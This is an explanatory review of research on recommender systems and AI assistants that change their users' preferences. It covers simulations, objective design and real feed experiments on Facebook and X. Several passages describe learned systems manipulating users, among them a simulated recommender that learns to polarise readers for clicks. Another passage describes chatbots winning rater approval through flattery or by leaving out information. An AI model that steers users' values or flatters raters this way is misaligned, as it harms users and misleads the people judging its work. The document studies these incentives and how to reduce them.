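The simulation assumes that recommendations change readers in two ways. Reader types become more loyal when they like the top article, because people tend to choose outlets that suit them. They also become more interested in the top article's topic. The researchers based this second rule on evidence that people who have seen a false news story are more likely to believe it later, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

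Suppose one type of reader has an interest of 0.6 in politics, 0.8 in sport and 0 in everything else. When the recommender puts politics at the top, the simulation adds 0.003 to the politics figure, then rescales all the interests so that their squares again add up to 1. Interest in politics rises to about 0.602, and interest in sport falls to about 0.799 even though the reader saw nothing about sport. Over many steps, such changes can leave a reader with narrower and more predictable tastes.

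The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the readership and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole readership.

Faster learning might explain some of the extra drift, because a more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often. The researchers therefore also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those with population-based training caused less drift than the others when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

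Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here. Each copy of the readership develops differently, so the best recommendations for one may not suit another. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for this environment.

The recommender was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It received the reader's type and estimated which article that reader would choose. This crude user model did not represent beliefs, emotions or weaknesses. The learners in the unit tests were even simpler, with one or two adjustable numbers and no users to model. A system can therefore change its users without any model of human psychology, so leaving such models out would not by itself prevent the problem. More detailed models could still make it worse, since extra drift appeared only among the more accurate recommenders.

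The toy service can't show how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers wrote the rule that showing an article increases interest in its topic and chose how strong the effect would be. Real readers may also get bored of a topic. The pattern of results held only if the mix of readers was fairly even at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. The experiment shows that a recommender in this simulated setting has an incentive to change its users, and that the training method affects whether it exploits that incentive.

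### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tried a different remedy in the same simulation. Designers can't easily say which preferences a user ought to have, so the method stops counting any gain that a system makes by changing the user's preferences, instead of rewarding the "right" ones.

The researchers first illustrate their method with an agent that must fetch an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1, but a person is blocking the short path. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The researchers instead calculate the rewards as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent can still use the short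 path.

For the news service, the researchers changed how population-based training scored the recommenders. One version calculated each score as if readers still had their original interests, and another as if their interests had developed under random recommendations. Across 100 runs, readers' interests drifted less than with normal scoring, and accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as much as before, which the researchers intended because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually led to more drift as accuracy improved.

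None of these methods stopped the drift completely. Even random recommendations changed the simulated readers' interests, because these readers come to like whatever they see. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where accidental influence does little harm.

The method also needs information about people. The researchers could look up each reader's interests in the simulation, but a real service would have to infer them and perhaps estimate how those interests would have developed without its recommendations. A developer who refused to model users' preferences could not use this protection.

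### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Economists and sociologists studied predictions that change what they predict long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them. In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

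Suppose a video service displays a video more prominently when it predicts that a person is likely to click on it, so that a predicted chance of *p* makes the actual chance 0.2 + 0.6*p*. When the service predicts 0.9, the person clicks 74% of the time. After retraining on this data, it predicts 0.74, and the click rate falls to about 64%. Further retraining brings both the prediction and the click rate to 50%, where they stay. The model is now performatively stable, meaning no other model would do better on the data that this one produces.

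But 0.5 is the worst prediction the service could make. Each outcome is either a click (1) or no click (0), so the prediction is always off by 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.25. If the service predicted 1, the extra prominence would raise the click rate to 80%. The prediction would then be right 80% of the time and off by 1 the other 20%, for an average squared error of 0.20. Predicting 0 would give the same error, because the service would bury the video and the click rate would fall to 20%. Both predictions are performatively optimal, meaning they have the lowest error once their own effects are counted.

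Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, divide this error into two parts. Learning reduces the first part, which is the model's error on current data. Steering reduces the second, which is the change in error that results when the model alters the data. If the service switches from predicting 0.5 to predicting 1, its error on current data rises from 0.25 to 0.50, because only half the outcomes are clicks. The higher click rate then lowers the error by 0.30, to 0.20. As in the prediction test, a prediction that is worse for current data ends up more accurate because it makes later outcomes more predictable.

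Ordinary retraining considers only the error on current data, so it leaves the incentive to steer users hidden. Finding the optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, finding the optimal model requires knowing how people would respond to many different models, whereas a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces. This difficulty offers some protection against steering, but less if a company tries many models on its users and keeps the best.

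Requiring predictions to be accurate on average doesn't solve the problem. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that calibrated predictors can always be found efficiently, no matter how predictions affect outcomes, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range. But some calibrated predictors, like the constant prediction of 0.5 in the video example, have the highest possible error and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

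Rewarding accuracy can also encourage false predictions. A service that predicts a 100% click rate when the real rate is 80% is overconfident, but it scores better than one that honestly predicts 50%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions affect outcomes, the prediction with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Scoring rules can bring the two arbitrarily close for yes-or-no questions if the prediction's influence is limited, but not for questions with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that standard rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it.

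### What repeated retraining does

Retraining can affect what people do even without an incentive to steer them. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of viewing, and promoting it adds half the watch time the platform predicted. Retraining settles on a prediction of 4 minutes, which is correct because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, but half of that viewing is a result of the prediction.

If promotion instead added 1.5 times the prediction, retraining from an initial prediction of 0 would give 2, then 5, then 9.5 minutes, and the predictions would keep growing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions prevents this growth. The predictions then settle at values proportional to each video's quality, however strong the platform's influence is. This is fairly reassuring for people who worry that feedback loops will always amplify a model's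 early mistakes.

This result has two important limits. If promotion affects some videos more than others, the final predictions no longer depend on quality alone. The proof also assumes that part of the watch time is independent of the model, but a platform that changed what viewers regard as a good video would influence that part too.

Retraining can also undermine attempts to fix a recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that retraining a short-video platform's recommender on data from a campaign strengthened the engagement loops the campaign was supposed to weaken. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), language models may be part of a similar loop, since they learn from people's preferences and also influence them.

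How much a company can gain from steering its users depends on how strongly it can influence them. *Performative Power* (2022) measures this influence as the largest average change in users' data that a company could cause by changing its algorithm. In the paper's economic model, personalising predictions increases this power, while competition between two interchangeable services eliminates it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result down the page changed its traffic by up to 66%. That is a large effect on clicks, but people may click a different result without wanting something different.

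## Which of a person's changing preferences should a system serve?

A woman called Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both her earlier rule and her current request.

The assistant may also have helped to change Alice's mind. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it could learn that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. She might then be truly content with a diet that would once have horrified her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of a person's successive preferences a system should satisfy.

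### A formal model of changing standards

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an optimisation horizon of H steps. Using a single reward function means assuming that a person would always judge the same event in the same way.

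A Dynamic Reward MDP drops this assumption. It consists of ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where Θ is the set of standards by which the person might judge events and θ is one of them. The transition function becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the joint probability of the next state and next standard given the current state, the current standard and the system's action. An action can therefore change the person's standard as well as the world. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score the person would give a step when judging it by θ.

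The symbol θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects the score, including preferences, beliefs and moods, because methods that learn rewards from clicks or ratings rarely separate these. A change in θ may therefore be a shift in preferences, the correction of a false belief or just tiredness.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total score when θ is used to score every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have.

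The paper's main example is Bob. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. His scores depend on his outlook:

| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standard | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's altered standard | +100 | −100 |

By his original standard, the system should never show him the content, even if he comes to want it, but by his altered standard, it should always show it. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

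Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standard and changes his outlook. The second and third score +100 each, so the total over three steps is +100. Doing nothing for three steps scores 3 × 10 = 30. The system therefore gets a higher total by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

Lowering Bob's first score to show that the change is very bad for him would only delay the problem. With a first score of −1,000, influencing him would still raise the total score over 13 steps or more. The original Bob could choose an even lower number to cancel any later gain, but the altered Bob could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. Adding up the scores also assumes that Bob's two outlooks use the same units, and that the value of a period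 is the sum of the values of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

Even if a system treats Bob's outlook as part of the state in an ordinary MDP, someone still has to decide how to score a whole history of events and outlooks. The researchers prove that once someone has made that decision, an ordinary MDP can represent it exactly.

### The standards that current training uses

Developers often make this decision unknowingly when they choose a training method. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning counts each click as reward when it happens, and the click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training therefore roughly maximises real-time reward, Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the sum that favoured influencing Bob.

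Reward modelling, which uses a second model's predictions of people's judgements as the reward, can apply a different standard. On one interpretation, the second model captures the person's initial outlook, θ₀, and training maximises Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). This seems safer because changing Bob no longer raises the score of later exposures, so three exposures now total −300.

However, the result depends heavily on when developers collect the judgements. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, every exposure scores +100, and the best policy is to keep showing him the content. If chance then restored his old outlook, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would give the same answers if the system had kept him in the same state.

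Lock-in could also affect someone who was about to outgrow a harmful way of thinking. If a therapy chatbot learned what a patient wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy thought patterns, it might encourage those patterns and delay him in questioning them. A system can also lock in preferences without persuading anyone. In a hypothetical cooking game, a player who at first cares only about serving finished soups would enjoy adding onions after trying it once. A robot partner that scored everything by the player's initial tastes would have an incentive to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot.

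Serving an initial preference can even require changing the person. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which asks whether a past ambition still gives someone a reason to act once the ambition has gone. In the paper's version, a man also called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every step −10. An assistant that serves only his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one.

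Chatbot training often comes closer to final reward, which scores everything by the person's outlook at the end. In the standard method, people compare answers after reading them, so an answer can influence the judgement that determines its score. Under final reward, influencing Bob is worthwhile even over a single step. Showing him the content scores +100, because he has already changed by the time he judges it, while doing nothing scores +10. Similarly, a chatbot may win a rater's approval by flattering them, sounding confident or leaving out information.

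### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each specifying what the system should maximise. The third column gives the best policy for Bob when he starts with his original outlook and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Notion | What determines the score | Policy for Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at each step | Influence him | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
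| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Influence him | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in old preferences or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives no credit for helping people develop better standards, and still makes Derek a poet |
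| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at each step, allowing only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Leave him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, counting one step only | Leave him alone | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Requires a contested moral choice, and can still lead people away from the chosen standard |
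| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could reach | Leave him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Natural shifts reward avoids one form of lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would recover after one step without the system, exposures after that step count against the system. But Derek's ambition would persist without the assistant, so the objective still favours making him a poet.

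The researchers propose ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. It requires a policy to score at least as well as doing nothing by every reachable standard. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ, where EU_θ is the expected total by standard θ, π is the policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. This permits influence that a person would welcome both before and after it. In Bob's case, any exposure lowers the total by his original standard, so only inaction passes.

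Inaction seems right for Bob but may be wrong in another case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. When energised, she scores a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no objective that uses only the numbers can do both. Others might object that a tired adult is entitled to be left alone. A fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but the researchers doubt that developers could obtain every morally relevant detail from users.

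Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. Their tiny, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. The researchers are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, since people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

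Designers who want a single standard for which preferences count might choose what the person would want if better informed. That standard handles some changes of mind, such as Alice giving up a diet because of a false claim about it. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that it does not resolve cases where a person's values genuinely change, because even a well-informed person's preferences can change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience.

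### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial remedy

With Bob's original scores, a horizon of two steps would protect him even under real-time reward, because two exposures total 0 while doing nothing totals 20. A longer horizon gives the system time to make up the points lost on the first exposure. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two standards and a permanent change. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss.

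A short horizon also prevents a system from learning any influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows, including useful influence such as teaching someone a difficult concept over many lessons.

However, some harmful influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait attracts more clicks now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that maximizes only the immediate reward will show clickbait to any user who still trusts its recommendations. With a longer horizon, the best policy in the paper's example avoids clickbait until the last step, when there are no later rewards to reduce. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

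A one-step horizon also doesn't help Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, since the next exposure scores +100. And developers can't always be sure that a system is short-sighted, as the failures with population-based training showed. The best horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a service and when their harms appear.

### Removing credit for changing the user

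Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the toy news service. This remedy applies to what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since it may be unethical for a company to decide which beliefs its system should promote.

The method scores each possible action, *a*, by the reward it would bring if the delicate state, Z, developed as it would have after a default action, *ā*. In simplified symbols, the system maximises U(*a*, Z_ā) instead of U(*a*, Z_a). This excludes any effect the action has on the reward through the person's preferences, but still counts its other effects. If the default for Bob is to do nothing, every planned exposure scores −100 because the calculation uses his original outlook, so the system leaves him alone.

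Designers can estimate Z_ā by fixing preferences or simulating a default policy, as in the news service, or by assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop. Carroll and colleagues class the method with natural shifts reward, and fixing preferences makes it resemble initial reward, so it shares some weaknesses of both. It would still encourage Derek to become a poet, because it would count his ambition in full but not his later unhappiness.

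As in the ice-cream task, the system adapts to changes it did not aim for, which could harm Bob. If a random recommendation made him a conspiracy theorist, the method would start from his new outlook, and the next exposure would score +100.

Such accidental influence is unlikely to do harm if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from competing sides. But if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them, a recommender that selected content only for interest would radicalise the user even if it gained nothing from the change. Proving that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which can take only one example.

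Designers must also know which parts of the world affect which others. Even then, experiments can't generally measure the quantity the method maximises when there is more than one step. An experiment can show what happens after a recommendation or after the default, but not what would have happened if the recommendation had affected everything except the reader's tastes. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate that.

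Finally, designers must make a moral choice about which parts of a person to treat as delicate. If the designers of a companion chatbot left loyalty unprotected, as the researchers did in the news service, the chatbot could still gain by making a lonely user depend on it.

### Is approval afterwards enough?

Another possible criterion is whether people endorse a change after it happens. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are small changes in how an institution presents a choice. By their test, a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein distinguishes nudges that help people get what they already want, or overcome a self-control problem, from nudges that shape the preferences by which people later judge them.

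Bob's case shows why nudges that shape preferences are a problem for the test. After three exposures to conspiracy content he approves of having been shown it, and after three steps of inaction he approves of the inaction, so the test accepts either policy. Choosing the one he approves of more strongly would favour conspiracy content, by 100 points to 10.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever option they took. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

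Pettigrew looks for an alternative in aggregate utility, which combines the values of a person's different selves. Any such rule needs a weight for each self. As a crude illustration, suppose the system scores all three steps by both of Bob's standards and takes a weighted average. Showing the content scores −300 by the original standard and +300 by the altered one, while doing nothing scores +30 and −300. With equal weights, showing the content averages 0 and doing nothing averages −135. Doing nothing scores higher only if Bob's original standard has more than about 65% of the weight.

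Requiring approval both before and after a change would protect Bob, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. More generally, it would rule out changes that people can appreciate only after going through them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value change or prevent legitimate change.

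To decide whether a system should follow a change in someone's preferences, developers need to know why the preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should ideally follow a change in moral judgement that reflects a well-formed preference, but might ignore one that arose because the person had stopped considering all the information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfying expressed preferences isn't a sufficient criterion, since a system could also satisfy them by shaping what people want.

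Ammann suggests judging a change by how it came about, especially by how far the person directed it and could have slowed or stopped it. This could distinguish Bob from Diana despite their identical scores. Bob objected to the content, and once it had changed him he no longer wanted to stop. If Diana installed the trainer herself, knows that it is nudging her and can turn it off, she has much more control than Bob had. Many recommendations fall in between. A person who takes up pottery after a recommender offers a few videos didn't set out to change, but could easily have stopped watching.

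A Dynamic Reward MDP can't directly represent Bob's opinion about being changed, because his standards score actions and states of the world but not changes from one standard to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such opinions to the model. They also argue against leaving preference change out of a system's design, since most systems that deal with people will affect their preferences anyway, and developers need to represent those effects to limit them.

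## Do recommender systems change what people believe and want?

The toy news service example does not show how much recommenders change real people. Simulations can show what a recommender would learn to do if users' tastes responded to it in a certain way, while experiments on social media measure the effects on actual users, nearly always through questions about their politics.

### A simulated user whose tastes can move

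Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict, before deploying a new recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. They tested their method on simulated users, representing each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle. The engagement an item produces is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

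At each step, the recommender offers a mix of content and the user picks an item, usually one close to their preference. The user's preference then shifts slightly, following an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be able to satisfy. The simulated users expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, so a feed dominated by one type of content gradually shifts their preferences towards it.

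The users start at around 130°. The researchers made them choose more consistently near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Consistent users engage more because they seldom pick something they don't like, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users all the way to 270°.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users far from their initial preferences and concentrated their preferences in one region of the circle. A recommender trained only on immediate engagement caused a similar but much weaker shift. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way, towards 80°.

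### Comparing a shift with a safe baseline

Carroll and colleagues measure how far a shift in a user's preferences departs from "safe" shifts, which they trust not to be especially harmful. They use the same two baselines as Farquhar and colleagues did in the toy news service: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

The distance D is the difference between how much a user values the items they chose under the recommender and how much they would have valued the same items with the baseline preference. It is defined as D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], where xₜ is the chosen item, uₜ is the user's actual preference and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the baseline preference. The dot stands for the cosine measure of engagement, and E for an average over possible outcomes.

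Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preference from 130° to 270°, and the user now picks an item at 270°. The item's value is 1 under the current preference and the cosine of 140°, or about −0.77, under the initial one. If random recommendations would have moved the preference to 80°, the item's value under that preference is the cosine of 190°, or about −0.98. The penalised training objective adds the three values with equal weight, so this choice scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. If the recommender had left the preference at 130° and the user had picked an item there, the values would be 1, 1 and 0.64, for a score of 2.64. Training on engagement alone would score the two outcomes equally.

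The table gives the total value of the users' choices under three of the recommenders.

| Preference used to value the choices | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Optimising for the long term raised engagement by 31%, but the choices became worthless when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of the shift in preferences but reduced engagement by about 30%, leaving the long-term recommender with slightly less engagement than the short-term one. A company that adopted the penalty would therefore lose all the engagement it had gained by optimising for the long term.

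The penalty also discourages new interests that the user is glad to have found, as do other objectives based on initial preferences or natural shifts in them. Random recommendations only roughly approximate life without a recommender.

### What it takes to estimate a shift

Calculating the figures in the table requires knowing the simulated users' true preferences and how they change. A real company has only a record of what it showed people and what they chose. To estimate a shift in preferences from this record, it must assume how preferences produce choices, because someone may click on an item out of strong interest or because everything else on the page was worse. It can then train a model to infer a user's changing preferences from their history.

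To predict the effect of a new recommender, the company simulates the user's next choice, adds it to the history and repeats the process. To estimate the natural baseline, it first has to infer what existing users preferred before they received months or years of recommendations, then simulate how those preferences would have developed with random recommendations. The company should train the model on records from many recommenders, since a model trained on only one type of feed may predict badly for another.

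In the simulation, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but made the worst one look better than it was. For a long-term recommender trained on simulated choices without the penalty, the true total of the three values was 3.36, but the estimate was 7.17. With the penalty, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. A company relying on these estimates would have known which system to prefer but not how much harm the other would do. With real users, it could compare predicted clicks with actual clicks, but it could never check the inferred preferences directly.

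The method also needs a more detailed user model than ordinary recommendation does, because the model has to represent how a person's tastes change as well as what they will click on next.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Under the paper's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

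In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also added a rule based on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users.

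Suppose one right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, from 40% to 44%. The user has only a 10% chance of clicking on the right-wing article, so showing it in place of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 20 left-wing articles follow, the recommender gains 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 expected clicks, which is more than it lost. If only five follow, it gains 0.2, which is less than it lost. Polarising a user therefore increases total clicks only if it happens early, while enough recommendations remain to make up for the loss.

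The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, and it learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the rule did not affect, mostly got centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

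The recommender's user model consisted only of six counts: the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked on. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without a description of polarisation. Without the counts, it could not have matched users with the articles that would polarise them.

Polarising users gained the recommender few extra clicks. A crude alternative that chose articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a much safer one performed about as well. The result also suggests that a company could forbid the polarising strategy without losing many clicks, at least under these assumptions.

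Both simulations, like the toy news service, were designed so that the recommender could change people. Only experiments with people can therefore show whether real recommenders can do something similar.

### Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one

The closest real test of removing a user model is to replace a personalised feed with one that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023).

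People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet over three months, the researchers found no significant change in how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics.

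The ranking algorithm may have had little influence on political attitudes, or it may have already changed them in ways that switching it off did not undo. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could distinguish between these explanations because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

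Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed people's political opinions. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who were moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, they shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

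Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, as in the earlier Facebook and Instagram study. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

One possible explanation is that people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts (11.7%, compared with 8.0%), especially those of political activists. In a small group who had installed a browser extension, the chronological feeds of people who had switched would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts at the end of the study than the feeds of people who had never switched.

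Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently because they differed from the rest in ways the survey did not capture, such as a stronger desire for control. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry.

If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, deleting a user model will not return people to the views they would have had without it. This matters for laws that require platforms to offer feeds without profiling, since most people who switch to such a feed will have used a ranked one for years.

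### How much of this comes from the user model?

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one removes more than the user model. Ranking algorithms also favour posts that are popular overall. In the X study, the average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm also added posts from accounts the user did not follow and cut the share of posts from news organisations from about 27% to 11%. Any of these changes could affect attitudes even without predictions about the individual user.

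Some of the effect on X may well have come from a general tilt toward conservative posts. The algorithm raised their share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. A feed that used no information about its readers could have had the same tilt. But the algorithm also promoted left-wing activists more strongly to Democrats and right-wing activists more strongly to Republicans and independents, which requires a user model.

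A chronological feed also still uses some information about the user, since the accounts a person follows can reveal a great deal about their interests. To isolate the user model's effect, researchers would need to compare a personalised feed with one that ranks the same pool of posts by general popularity. None of these experiments included that comparison.

### Changing what ranks highly

Researchers can also leave a personalised feed in place and change only where certain posts appear. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to do this for 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts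 with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down, added more of them or changed nothing. It reduced people's exposure to these posts by 91% in one experiment and increased it by 23% in the other. The extension deleted nothing, which was meant to avoid concerns about censorship, according to a report by Northeastern University.

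Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes a small effect sound large because the national average moves slowly, but a change of two degrees in one week is still notable.

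The feeds also affected people's moods. In short surveys placed among the posts, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment. The change in feelings towards the other party did appear in that survey, but participants took it the day after the experiment ended, so the survey doesn't show how long the change lasted.

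The rule that moved posts down was based only on their text and was the same for every reader. Content can therefore change how people feel about their opponents even when it isn't tailored to each reader. Changing what a feed promotes, without changing the user model, may also reduce the harm. Time spent, reposts and likes did not change significantly, which suggests that a platform could do this without losing much engagement, although a larger study might detect a small drop.

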